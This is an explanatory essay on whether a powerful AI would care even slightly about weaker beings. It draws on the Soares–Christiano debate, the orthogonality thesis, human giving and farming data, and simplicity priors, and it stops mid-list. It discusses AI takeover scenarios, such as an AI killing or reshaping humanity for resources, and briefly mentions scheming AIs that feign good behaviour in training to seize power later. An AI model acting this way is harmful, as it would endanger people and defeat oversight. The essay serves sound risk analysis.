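# Is kindness rare among possible minds? A priori arguments and the evidence of one evolved example

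## The question and the dispute it comes from

Whether kindness is rare among possible minds is disputed in the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), and the question draws on philosophy of mind and probability theory. The question is how likely a mind is to care at all about beings weaker than itself, if all we know about it is that it is intelligent. Humans are intelligent and seem to care about weaker beings, at least a little, so we also have to ask how much that one case should change the answer.

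Some writers hold that caring about the weak is one arbitrary goal among countless others, so almost no possible mind would have it. Others reply that nobody has a sound way to assign such probabilities, and that the only intelligent species we know is slightly kind. The disagreement matters to people who worry about AI because a very powerful AI system might be able to keep humans alive while giving up almost nothing, so whether it did could depend on whether it cared about them a tiny bit or not at all.

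In the narrow sense used here, a mind is kind if it gives some weight, as an end in itself, to what existing weaker agents want, even when they have no power to reward or punish it. (An agent is anything that pursues goals.) A mind's degree of kindness is the share of its resources it would use to help such agents get what they want.

### Preferences and the squiggle maximizer

A mind's preferences are, roughly, its ranking of the ways the world could turn out. Theorists often write such a ranking as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the mind likes better. When an agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, it can multiply the utility of each action's possible outcomes by their probabilities, add up the results for each action, and take the action with the highest total. Real people are much messier than this, but the idealization makes it easy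 to describe minds very unlike ours.

In *Paperclip maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI-risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes about the simplest agent imaginable. Its utility function is proportional to the number of paperclips in existence multiplied by how long each one lasts. If offered a choice between a machine that is sure to make 10 paperclips and one with an even chance of making 30 or none, it takes the gamble, because an expected 15 is more than 10 and nothing else about the machines matters to it.

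Many writers now call this agent a squiggle maximizer. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, too many readers had pictured an AI that somebody ordered to make paperclips, and concluded that we should be careful what we ask for. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a different failure, in which the builders try to give the AI one goal but it ends up with a different internal goal that looks completely arbitrary to humans. "Squiggle" stands for whatever the AI ends up pursuing, such as a tiny molecular shape of no worth to anyone.

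The squiggle maximizer has no grudge against people. It would study physics and improve its own intelligence. It would act friendly as long as that led to more squiggles, and it would take people apart for materials if that led to more. It would not change its goal, because it judges its options by how many squiggles they produce, and a future self with a different goal would make fewer.

### Why almost any goal is possible

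The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, picturing intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles. It is the standard reply to the common first reaction that a very intelligent agent could not keep wanting something pointless. By "intelligence" Bostrom means, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for good plans can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very unintelligent agent may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

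Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, adds a thought experiment. Suppose aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of them, and we would remember to eat and to do useful research along the way. A mind that wanted paperclips without being paid for them could therefore reason the same way. The weak form of the thesis is that such a mind is possible. The strong form is that the mind also need not be twisted, inefficient or confused about itself, and that it would have no difficulty pursuing the goal beyond the difficulty of the goal itself.

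Neither form of the thesis implies anything about how common such minds are or how often anyone would meet one. The thesis has the shape "there exists at least one possible agent such that", as Arbital puts it, and the same space of designs contains nice AIs. One argument in the article is that if a million bits are enough to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and any claim that *some* mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. This applies equally to minds that love squiggles and minds that love hedgehogs.

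Any string of twelve characters is a possible password, and most such strings are gibberish. These facts wouldn't help you much in guessing what people choose, because people don't pick passwords at random from all the possible strings. You would have to know something about how minds come into being to know how common a goal is, just as you have to know something about people to know how common a password is.

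Bostrom notes in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent whatever goal we liked. He thinks an intelligent alien from a social species might well have motives related to cooperation, whereas an artificial mind need not care about such things "even to the slightest degree", and that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. These are further claims about where minds come from, and they need separate support. People still argue about the gap between which minds are possible and which are likely. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that weird minds are possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it. It disputes the expectation that a mind able to reflect on itself and improve itself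 would stay tied to some thin goal it picked up in training.

### Priors, likelihoods and posteriors

To get from what is possible to what is probable, people on both sides of the kindness debate borrow the vocabulary of Bayesian statistics. Your prior is the probability you give a claim before taking some piece of evidence into account. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be if the claim were true. Your posterior is the probability you should give the claim once you have the evidence, and Bayes's rule ties the three together:

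posterior = prior × likelihood ÷ overall probability of the evidence

Suppose you arrive in a strange town where the buses run late either half the time or one time in twenty, and you don't know which. Friends have told you the service is decent, so you give the bad possibility a prior of 30%. Then your first bus is late. The likelihood of a late bus is 50% if the service is bad and 5% if it is good. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.15 for bad service and 0.035 for good service, which add up to 0.185. Your posterior for bad service is 0.15 ÷ 0.185, or about 81%.

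So one late bus can change your estimate a lot. It would have much less effect on a visitor who arrived almost certain that the service was good. If that visitor started with a one-in-a-thousand probability that the service was bad, the same late bus would raise it to about 1%.

In the argument about kindness, humans are the evidence. The prior is the probability we would give to kindness being common among minds *a priori*, meaning on general grounds, before looking at any actual mind. The exchange that set off the present debate includes disagreements about both the prior and what the evidence is.

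### The exchange between Soares and Christiano

The exchange took place in 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion of AI risk happens. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, had published *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post arguing that a powerful AI wholly indifferent to humans would kill them. It could use the energy in living things and from the sun, and humans, having built one superintelligence, might build a second that could cause trouble for the first. Near the end, Soares briefly answered readers who expect the AI to care about humans at least a tiny bit. He wrote that getting an AI to care even that much is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment, that is, getting AI systems to have the goals we want them to have.

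Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in the comments that Soares had passed too quickly over the central issue. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. Keeping the Earth livable might slow its expansion by about a month, a tiny loss compared with what it could eventually reach. With so little to gain, even a very faint preference for or against human survival would decide whether it killed them. He also pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on many things, including respect for gods that people are fairly sure do not exist. Soares answered that his post was only about complete indifference, and that he had little interest in discussing the rest in depth.

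The rest came up again under his next post on the subject, "Cosmopolitan values don't come free". By cosmopolitan values Soares meant broad, inclusive ones, such as the wish that alien minds should get to enjoy whatever they enjoy. He holds these values himself, but he argued that they are human values and that other minds will not find them compelling just because they are generous. In one of his parables, friendly humans meet the drones of an Ant Queen, who would happily kill the humans for their resources if the humans were weaker. The humans ask whether sentient life doesn't naturally respect other sentient life. No, the drones reply, "that's a you thing". The other parable illustrates that complex goals need not produce anything worth having. In it, an AI with such goals destroys all life within reach and fills the galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that have no audience.

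Christiano began his long comment by accepting that such values would not arise automatically. He disputed the view, which he thought this post and Yudkowsky's writing conveyed, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them for trivial gains. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI's degree of kindness would be below one in a trillion, though he allowed that grouping Soares with Yudkowsky might be unfair to Soares. He estimated that humans would collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting what weak agents want. He found it odd to be sure that the next smart mind would be a million times less kind than the only one we have examined.

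He then went through a list of arguments that kindness is unlikely, two of which bear directly on priors and evidence. The first was that kindness seems rare *a priori*, and that a single case can't change this much. Christiano replied that the prior is itself a poorly grounded guess. Kindness in such small amounts takes so few resources that evolution would hardly select against it, so its presence depends on inductive biases, meaning the tendency of a process such as evolution or machine training to produce some solutions rather than others that would do equally well. He thought nobody knows those biases well enough for the guess to outweigh even one observation.

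The other argument was that kindness is a totally random thing to want, like squiggles, and so should make up far less than a trillionth of a typical mind's preferences. Christiano had doubts about the reasoning, but his main answer was again to point to humans. Their minds evolved, and kindness makes up more than a millionth of their preferences, so "evidently it's just not that rare".

Soares did not accept the observation. He renamed the quality "pseudokindness", because he thought the ordinary word had too many other associations, and he doubted that humans have even a millionth of it. He agreed that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing humans in precisely the right way, those humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he argued that a mind can "care" about the "preferences" of "weak agents" in a great many ways, and that most of them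 don't leave humans alive and well.

### Where the two sides stand

Soares said he had not really tried to quantify his confidence that an AI's form of caring would fail to save us, and was not sure whether he would go above 90%. Later in the thread, he wrote that the conversation was moving him toward thinking that an AI with more or less random drives would warp existing humans in some direction it liked instead of killing them.

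Christiano put about 50% on an AI takeover killing billions of people. This figure and Soares's 90% measure different things, because most of the deaths Christiano feared had causes other than an AI's complete indifference to humans. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* he listed AI systems at war with each other, AI systems too weak to seize power without killing people, and AI systems with some positive reason to want humans gone. He thought each of these more likely than an AI killing out of indifference. He said that good arguments might bring the probability of an AI being kind down to 50% or somewhat lower, but that "~0% seems like a joke".

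Christiano kept the dispute narrow. He was asking about tiny amounts of kindness, enough for a trivial effort on behalf of a weaker species but not for a real sacrifice. He excluded spite and any other strong preference that human survival would frustrate. He also excluded bargaining, including "acausal trade", in which parties who can never communicate still strike a kind of deal, each by reasoning about what the other would do. Christiano thought trade very relevant to whether AI systems would kill everyone, but it is not evidence of kindness. An AI that spares humans because it expects something in return is like the Ant Queen, who holds back because the humans are strong.

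Neither man has used the argument to play down the danger. Christiano called a takeover a serious and probably irreversible mistake even if nobody dies, and thought that people who insist everyone will certainly die only make themselves look unreasonable. Soares cares most about what happens to the wider universe, and thinks a small reserve of surviving humans would do little to make up for losing it.

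The disagreement has continued. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters", because they think caring about us in the right way is a narrow target. By contrast, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI control group Redwood Research, gives a probability of perhaps 85% that an AI in power would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. That figure includes motives that come from trade, which Christiano had set aside, so it is not an estimate of kindness alone. Given a takeover, the notes still put expected deaths at about half of all living people and the chance of extinction at about 25%. A commenter on the notes, who shared many of the same intuitions, put the probability of an AI caring even a little for any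 reason at no more than 10 to 15%, and the probability of it caring because of preferences it got from training at about 1%.

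## What counts as kindness, and whether humans show it

Christiano's case depends on humans being kind. In the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he used "kindness" to mean "caring about whatever weak agents happen to actually exist". He said the term wasn't great but was the best short one he had.

Christiano uses cows as an example. He thinks that humans care a little about the actual cows, as well as liking, in some cases, how they look in a field. Someone who cared only about their looks could swap them for better-looking cow-shaped objects. We try to understand what cows want and to avoid doing things to them that they would find crazy if they could follow what was going on. We do kill them, but for something we value, and he doesn't think we would do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

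### Measuring kindness

Besides the share of resources a mind would spend on helping, Christiano suggested two other informal measures of how kind it is. One is how much weight it gives to helping relative to its other aims. For the other, you picture the mind as a group of smaller agents that bargain with each other and estimate what fraction of them are kind.

These measures can give different results. Suppose a mind gives a weight of one millionth to helping the weak and the remaining weight to making squiggles. If each extra unit of resources achieves the same amount for either aim, however much has already been spent, the mind puts everything into squiggles, the aim with the larger weight. It would spend on helping only if a unit spent there achieved about a million times as much as a unit spent on squiggles.

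The result changes if returns diminish. Say that the satisfaction from each aim grows with the logarithm of what the mind spends on it, so that each doubling of the budget brings the same gain. If *h* is the share that goes to helping, the mind chooses *h* to maximize

*w* log *h* + (1 − *w*) log(1 − *h*)

At the maximum, *w*/*h* = (1 − *w*)/(1 − *h*), which gives *h* = *w*. Now a mind with a weight of one millionth spends one millionth of its resources on helping. So you can't predict what a mind will do just from knowing that it "cares a tiny bit". The share of resources is the measure that matters most to the weaker party, because it describes what they would receive.

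### What the definition leaves out

Christiano's line between kindness and trade is hard to draw in humans. People often help the weak because they think they would want help if their positions had been reversed, which sounds a bit like a bargain. Christiano didn't think it mattered much whether we call this kindness, common-sense morality or decision theory, as long as nobody counts it twice.

Kindness also differs from utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much well-being as possible. In the essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with unlimited power would use people as raw material, just as a squiggle maximizer would. Human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently, so the utilitarian could get more of it by taking us apart and building "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. A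 kind mind, by contrast, gives weight to beings who already exist and don't want to be taken apart.

Carlsmith calls this quality niceness, and he thinks its key feature is a direct response to what others want. If a nice person woke up in a civilization of aliens and was strong enough to kill them all, the fact that they didn't want to die would itself be a reason not to do it. The nice person would also help the aliens on their own terms when that took little effort, but wouldn't have to adopt their goals. Carlsmith rejects the extreme view that one should care only about satisfying everybody's preferences, partly because that would include the preferences of sadists.

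A mind can be kind without sharing human values. Carlsmith imagines a sect of people who love paperclips. They obey the law, treat their neighbors well and fill their garages with boxes of paperclips. Over time they become the most powerful group on Earth, entirely by fair means, and most of the resources of the future go into paperclips. Everybody else keeps a very large backyard to live in as they please. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste of potential, but a very different kind of disaster from the paperclip lovers killing their neighbors and taking their things.

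The opposite case is a mind that shares nearly all human values and still makes a bad future. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, since engineers who could get that close could presumably add the missing value too. The example is also slightly awkward, because caring about what other people want is a human value, and a mind that had it might notice that people were asking for something different.

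### Many ways to satisfy a preference

Soares gave examples of how caring about weak agents' preferences could turn out badly for them. In one, a "pico-pseudokind" AI, which devotes a trillionth of its resources to pseudokindness, grants people's wishes, and only the most careful people wish for things that leave them alive and well. In another, the AI sets out to satisfy a baby's preferences and has to decide whether to let the baby grow up. The baby has no view on this, and the preferences of the adult it would become don't exist yet.

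Soares's standard for getting this right was what Yudkowsky calls "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought for longer and were more the people they wished to be. An AI could instead aim at what people say they want, what their behavior suggests they want, or whatever they come to want after some hasty philosophy. Soares accepts that a superintelligence could work out what we would want on reflection, but he worries that nothing would make it care about that version of our preferences over all the others.

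The supplement to If Anyone Builds It describes more ways an AI's caring could go wrong. An AI that grants wishes with no safeguards destroys humanity the first time somebody wishes for it. One that builds people a small world and fulfills all their desires also fulfills the spiteful and vengeful ones, including those that people might have outgrown. Another AI governs by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, while its subjects grow wiser and chafe at the rules. An AI that counts every animal as a person builds a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares call these illustrations, not predictions, and expect that the real outcome would be stranger.

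They also argue that a mind's preferences interfere with each other. People who want to preserve nature would still, given the power, probably do something about mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that eat their hosts alive, because they also care about suffering. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to change them.

These examples show that the future could be awful even if a mind cares about us a little. They are weaker evidence about how likely such futures are, because a long list of bad ways to care doesn't show how often a mind would end up with one of them.

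### Asking first, and leaving others alone

Christiano thought Soares was making a common thing sound exotic. If creatures plainly hate the help that ordinary people give them, the people try something else. He allowed that some utilitarians who hadn't thought about it much might "help" humans in a way most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he thought this was an unusual feature of utilitarians. He expected most helpers to ask the humans, learn that they didn't want to be murdered, and respect that.

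Christiano illustrated the point by reversing the roles. In his example, humans are about to meet a weaker species that can talk to us and whose preferences are very alien but about as consistent as ours. We have no reason to kill them. Before we arrive, one of them hopes we will let them live their lives using a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is sure we will remake their society into something as bad, by their standards, as death. Christiano finds the first outcome much more believable. He said that trying to respect someone's preferences usually involves respecting their autonomy, and that you don't need a theory of extrapolated volition to avoid killing everyone.

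Soares replied that he was worried about creatures whose preferences aren't very consistent, not creatures who object to the help. Asking the inconsistent ones for permission at every step wouldn't protect them, because they could agree each time and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He mentioned teenagers with silly philosophies, who might permanently commit themselves to those philosophies if somebody gave them the power.

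Another commenter asked Soares why the helper couldn't leave the aliens alone. If you're afraid of ruining somebody by giving them power before they have the wisdom to use it, you can withhold the power. And if you care about what they want, you can also care about how they would prefer to make up their minds. A different commenter proposed strict non-interference as a first approximation to pseudokindness, in which the helper would set aside some resources for the weaker beings and their surroundings and leave them undisturbed.

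*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects the small literature on this idea. The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses "boundary" for anything that roughly separates cause and effect on one side from cause and effect on the other, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. He and his colleagues believe that the principles for respecting boundaries are simple enough to carry over from one species to another. If that is right, leaving others alone is a less arbitrary target than the full range of human values. Another researcher, known as Davidad, wants to use boundaries as a minimal safety condition for AI, and accepts that it would demand fairly little. An AI that protected people's boundaries would keep them safe from violence and pandemics but wouldn't cure cancer, because a cancer grows inside the boundary.

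Defining kindness as non-interference has its own difficulties. A commenter on the compilation pointed out that surgeons cut people open, and that we want them to. The compiler answered that the patient has consented. The commenter's other case is harder. Suppose an AI runs the whole economy until humans have forgotten how to do it themselves, and then stops. Everybody starves, even though the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. The compiler suggested that this might count as a kind of theft if the AI had promised its support, but that answer doesn't cover an AI that made no promise.

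The supplement also has a case like this. An AI digitizes everyone's brain to save space, puts the digital people in a simulated environment and leaves them alone, and the first of them to master the environment becomes a permanent dictator. Most of the trouble here comes from what the AI did before it stepped back. An AI that really left humans alone would have to leave them their bodies and limit its own expansion enough to keep the planet habitable. Because it would have to give up some of its growth, even this simplest form of kindness takes more than indifference.

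### Do humans clear one part in a million?

We can use actual spending to check Christiano's estimate that human kindness comes to well over a millionth. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of about $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates. A millionth of that is about $126 million. For a person with an income of $60,000, a millionth is six cents a year.

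These thresholds are low. One charity, the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, takes in more than $300 million a year, over twice the one-millionth threshold for the entire world. Most of its work is for cats and dogs, which people like having around, but a donor in Ohio gets no company from a dog in a New York shelter.

Governments spend far more on foreign aid. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, counted about $212 billion in official aid from its donor members in 2024, roughly 1,700 times the threshold of a millionth of world output. Several large donors have made deep cuts since then. Governments also give much of this aid out of self-interest, to win allies and open markets, and more than a tenth of the 2024 total paid for refugees inside the donor countries. But more than 99.9% of the aid would have to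 be self-interested before the rest fell below the threshold. That is hard to believe, because the aid includes food for people in famines who will never be able to return the favor.

Conservation is a less clear case. *Financing Nature* (Andrew Deutz and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the world spends between $124 billion and $143 billion a year on biodiversity, about a thousand times the threshold. Some of this money protects water supplies and other things people use. Much of the rest protects species and landscapes, which is different from giving individual animals what they want. Conservationists sometimes kill large numbers of rats or goats to save a rare bird. Someone who wants tigers to exist may be closer to the admirer of cow-shaped objects than to Christiano's kind person.

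So the spending figures support Christiano on how much kindness humans show, especially toward weaker humans. They leave more doubt about the motive for the spending and about how much of the kindness extends to other species.

### Giving in the laboratory

Economists have tried to isolate the motive with the dictator game. An experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, a sum of money and lets them decide how much, if any, to share with another participant, usually a stranger. The recipient can't refuse, retaliate or return the favor. A dictator who cared only about money would keep everything.

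Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011) combined the results of more than a hundred published studies, covering 616 versions of the experiment. On average, dictators gave away about 28% of the money. About 36% gave nothing, about 17% split it equally, and about 5% gave all of it. Dictators gave more when the recipient seemed deserving.

An average of 28% is far more than a millionth, but the two numbers measure different things. In these experiments, the stakes are small, the money is a windfall, and the recipient is another human being. Dictators can also guess that the experimenters are studying whether they share. The results therefore don't show that people would give 28% of their wealth to strangers, let alone to animals such as chickens.

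The participants who gave nothing are also hard to interpret. With $10 to divide, the smallest possible gift is one cent, a thousandth of the money, so the game can't distinguish someone whose degree of kindness is a millionth from someone whose degree is zero. The game does show how much people vary. If an AI's values resembled those of one randomly chosen person rather than humanity's combined values, the average would be a poor guide to how kind the AI would be.

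### Factory farming

The most obvious evidence on the other side is how people treat farm animals. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. A typical meat chicken lives for about six weeks in a shed with thousands of others. People pay far more for the products of this system than they give to charities that try to improve it.

This doesn't strictly contradict Christiano. He was talking about trivial efforts, and giving up cheap meat would be a real sacrifice for many people. He also said that cows get only a small part of human kindness. But his measure counts what people spend on helping without subtracting what they spend on harming. If it did, human kindness toward chickens would be well below zero.

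A better test would be a case where mercy costs very little. Egg producers kill roughly seven billion male chicks a year, soon after hatching, because the chicks will never lay and aren't worth fattening. Machines can now identify the males before they hatch, which adds perhaps a cent or two to the price of each egg sold. Someone who eats 200 eggs a year would pay an extra two to four euros, or 50 to 100 millionths of an income of €40,000. Germany and France have banned the killing, with some exceptions in France, so some societies have paid tens of millionths of income for the sake of chicks alone. Most countries allow the killing, though many of their citizens have probably never heard of it.

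Sympathy for animals doesn't always include wanting them to go on existing. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free* loathed factory farming and would have spent a large fraction of their own resources to end it. They liked chickens and wished them well, but "would not bat an eyelid" at a future with no chickens, and concluded that Christiano's one known example was less benevolent than he thought. It matters a lot to a chicken, or a human in the chicken's position, how that future comes about. If humans stopped breeding chickens and let the last ones die of old age, no living chicken need lose anything it wanted, but chickens killed to make room for something nicer would. The comment doesn't make clear which of these the commenter would accept.

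### Would we rather improve them?

Soares doubted the premise for a different reason. He thought humans do care about weaker beings, but what we want for them is mixed up with what we want in general. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same $5 could help them rise above their condition and learn the meaning of friendship. He guessed that if humans met a young alien civilization, we would sooner teach it about friendship than fulfill its desires or leave it alone.

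A mind may therefore spend nothing on even a very cheap good, because it won't spend $5 on satisfying the fish if it would rather spend the same $5 on a nearby alternative. Soares considered whether we would do both, say by making two copies of the alien civilization, but was skeptical. So by his account, humans may be kind in the everyday sense and still have no pseudokindness.

Human history has examples of both attitudes. For much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the governments of the United States and Canada took Indigenous children from their families and put them in boarding schools meant to replace their languages and customs. Many of the people who ran the schools thought they were improving the children. India, on the other hand, forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have shot arrows at visitors to keep them away. The Sentinelese have nothing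 to offer India and couldn't resist its navy, but India leaves them alone, partly because visitors could bring diseases that would kill them. Since the 1980s, Brazil has also had a policy of not seeking contact with isolated peoples in the Amazon.

These examples fit Christiano's picture of helpers who eventually notice a refusal, though the boarding schools went on for generations before the governments noticed. They don't show what people would do if they could redesign another species. Some participants in the thread expected that [kindness of this sort would not survive long reflection](#). Whether it would depends on how a mind's preferences change as it examines them.

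### Broad and narrow definitions

The strength of the human example depends on how we define kindness. If it means satisfying some of what weaker agents want, as an end in itself, then humans are far more than a millionth kind, and Christiano's premise is about as safe as a claim about human nature can be. But the AI that grants ruinous wishes is also kind by this definition, so learning that an AI is kind would be little comfort.

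If kindness means giving weaker agents the future they would choose after long and careful thought, humans who met a kind AI would do very well. But it is hard to name any species that humans have treated this way, so Soares could fairly say that there are no known examples of such kindness.

Christiano's own version lies in between. His helpers find out what the weaker party wants and stop when it objects. Humans often behave like this with each other, but much less reliably with animals, who can't object in words. This kind of kindness would probably be enough to keep the recipients alive, which is all Christiano was arguing about, though it wouldn't protect them from choices they made willingly and later regretted.

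## The argument that kindness is as rare as any arbitrary goal

Humans may be slightly kind and still be very unusual among possible minds. Christiano summed up the argument for this in one sentence so that he could reject it. With the support that Yudkowsky and Soares give it elsewhere, it goes like this:

1. A mind could have any of a vast number of sets of preferences.
2. Kindness is one specific target among them.
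3. Nothing general, such as the demands of intelligence or the facts about the world, favors kindness over the alternatives.
4. So kindness makes up far less than a trillionth of generic preferences.

The first premise, that there are very many possible minds, is hard to deny. Arbital, for example, counts 2^1,000,000 of them. But a large number of minds doesn't make kindness rare. If half of them were kind, there would be 2^999,999 kind minds.

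Yudkowsky and Soares defend the second premise with examples of caring that goes wrong. How specific a target kindness is depends on how it is defined. A mind devoted to one exact shape of squiggle is close to a single point in the space of possible minds. Kind minds fill a region of that space because they could differ in many other ways. For example, one might love clocks and another might hate noise. The region is larger if granting ruinous wishes counts as kindness.

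The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that nothing favors kindness. If something did, the number of alternatives would matter about as little as the number of gibberish strings matters to someone guessing passwords. Yudkowsky thinks nothing does because goals differ from beliefs. An agent with false beliefs makes predictions that fail, and the failures push it toward the truth. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism*, Yudkowsky writes that for the choice of a utility function "there are unbounded degrees of freedom", and failed predictions don't correct that choice in the same way. Soares adds in *Niceness is unnatural* that many other traits could have served the same function that kindness served for our ancestors.

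### Why Yudkowsky expects small squiggles

Yudkowsky expects tiny squiggles because many utility functions give one point for each object of some kind. A mind that wants as many points as possible from a limited stock of matter will make the smallest objects that still count. People economize in a similar way. We don't build paperclips the size of skyscrapers, and we buy cookies that cost a dollar, not a hundred thousand dollars, so that we have something left for more of what we enjoy.

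Yudkowsky calls this an obvious kind of guess and says that nothing later in his argument depends on it. The AI might build giant mechanical clocks, or nickel squiggles the size of a solar system. His argument requires only that the things it makes have no value, even to someone with very broad sympathies. When a reader asked him for odds, he put the chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles at about one in four, and thought he might be off by a factor of ten or a hundred in either direction. Applying a factor of a hundred to the odds gives a range from about 0.3% to 97%.

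He also said that it wouldn't shock him if an AI's goals turned out far more complicated than human ones. The complexity of the goals matters more for kindness than the size of the squiggles does. A mind with a single goal can be kind only if kindness is that goal, but a mind with many preferences has more chances to include some kindness. The assumption of one point per object also matters, because without diminishing returns a mind may devote no resources to a goal it gives little weight.

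Others expect small squiggles because they expect simple goals. Intelligence involves finding short descriptions of complicated things, so a mind might also compress its own goals as it becomes more intelligent. Some of the simplest goals let a mind score each small region of space separately and add up the scores, which is roughly what a squiggle maximizer does. Critics answer that smarter creatures also represent more things. A dog seems to have more complicated goals than a paramecium, and a person more complicated goals than a dog.

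### Counting bits

To get from "one target among many" to a number such as a trillionth, we need a rule for dividing probability among the possibilities. One popular rule favors simple goals. We write every goal in some fixed code of ones and zeros, and give a goal that needs *k* bits a weight of about

2^(−*k*)

This is the chance of producing that description by flipping a coin *k* times. If no complete description is also the beginning of a longer one, the weights of all the goals add up to at most one, so we can treat them as probabilities.

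The weights shrink quickly as the number of bits grows. A goal of 20 bits gets about one chance in a million, and a goal of 40 bits gets about one in a trillion. Forty bits is only five characters of ordinary computer text. The word "kindness" takes 64 bits, which would put it far below a trillionth, and "squiggles" takes 72, which would give it an even lower weight. Spelling is a poor measure of how complicated a goal is, but it illustrates how much the answer can depend on the code.

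We also have to add up the weights of all the descriptions that would count as kind. If there were 1,024 of them, each 50 bits long, their combined weight would be 2^10 × 2^(−50), or 2^(−40), the same as the weight of a single description ten bits shorter.

The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. This depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of the program needed to translate one language into the other, but that this constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which their favorite hypothesis is written "0". Theorists often ignore the constant, which is reasonable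 when the descriptions they are comparing are much longer. But the dispute here concerns 40 bits, and very few translation programs are that short.

Suppose first that we have to write goals in terms of particles and their positions. A squiggle is fairly easy to specify: we list a few dozen atoms, say how they are joined, and ask for as many copies as possible. "Do what the existing agents want" is much harder. The program has to identify which clumps of particles are agents, infer what they want even though they often fail to act in ways that would achieve it, and rate possible futures accordingly. Nobody knows how long such a program would be. If it took only a thousand lines of 40 characters each, it would come to 320,000 bits, for a weight of 2^(−320,000). The weight of squiggles would also be below a trillionth, but it would still exceed that of kindness by an enormous factor.

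The comparison changes if we describe goals in the mind's own concepts. A mind that can outwit weaker agents presumably already has the concepts of "agent" and "want", because it needs them to predict what those agents will do. Carlsmith makes a similar point in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training only as a way to gain power later. He argues that the relevant measure is how much complexity it adds to turn a concept the mind already has into a goal. "Pleasure" may be a simpler idea than "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, but it isn't obvious that someone who understands both needs a more complicated mind to pursue wabi-sabi.

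On this view, the goal can point to a concept the mind already has instead of spelling it out again. Carlsmith imagines a mind with 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion. Each can have its own 50-bit label, so a pointer needs at most 50 bits on average. He offers this as a rough aid to intuition, and he was comparing scheming AI systems with other kinds, not estimating how common kindness is.

We can estimate the weight of kindness in the same way. A very large English dictionary has around 500,000 words, so a label for each takes 19 bits. If the mind has a single concept that matches kindness, pointing to it takes 19 bits, and the weight is about one in 500,000. If the mind must build the goal from four concepts, such as "do", "existing", "agent" and "want", it needs 76 bits, and the weight is less than one in 10^22. But an efficient code gives common concepts shorter labels, just as Morse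 code gives common letters shorter signals. At eight bits for each of the four concepts, the total is 32 bits, and the weight is about one in four billion. A trillionth falls within the range of these estimates, so we can't tell from description length alone whether the weight of kindness is above or below it.

The difficulty Yudkowsky and Soares see in interpreting "what agents want" adds to the number of bits needed to specify kindness. If a mind could understand the phrase in a thousand ways and only one was acceptable to the agents, picking out that one would take about ten more bits. But in a note in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they accept that nobody would need to list every human value to make an AI that does what we mean. The AI's goal could in some sense point at humanity and at what humans are trying to do. They think giving an AI such a goal is a hard problem that today's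 methods are very unlikely to solve, but that humanity might solve eventually.

So squiggles are far simpler to describe than kindness in the language of physics, but most of that advantage disappears in the language of a mind that understands agents. Kindness is still rare in that language, because such a mind could have so many other goals. But it is about as rare as any other goal with a description of similar length, and description length gives us no reason to think it is rarer.

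### Drawing a utility function at random

Another rule ignores simplicity and treats all outcomes alike. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, wanted to know what we could predict about an agent if we had no idea what it was ultimately after. He takes a finite list of possible outcomes and imagines drawing the agent's utility function at random, under three conditions:

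- The draw is symmetric. If you swap the utilities of any outcomes, the new function is exactly as likely as the old one.
- Every range of utility functions has some chance of coming up, however small.
- The agent has zero probability of rating all outcomes equally, since such an agent would have no goals.

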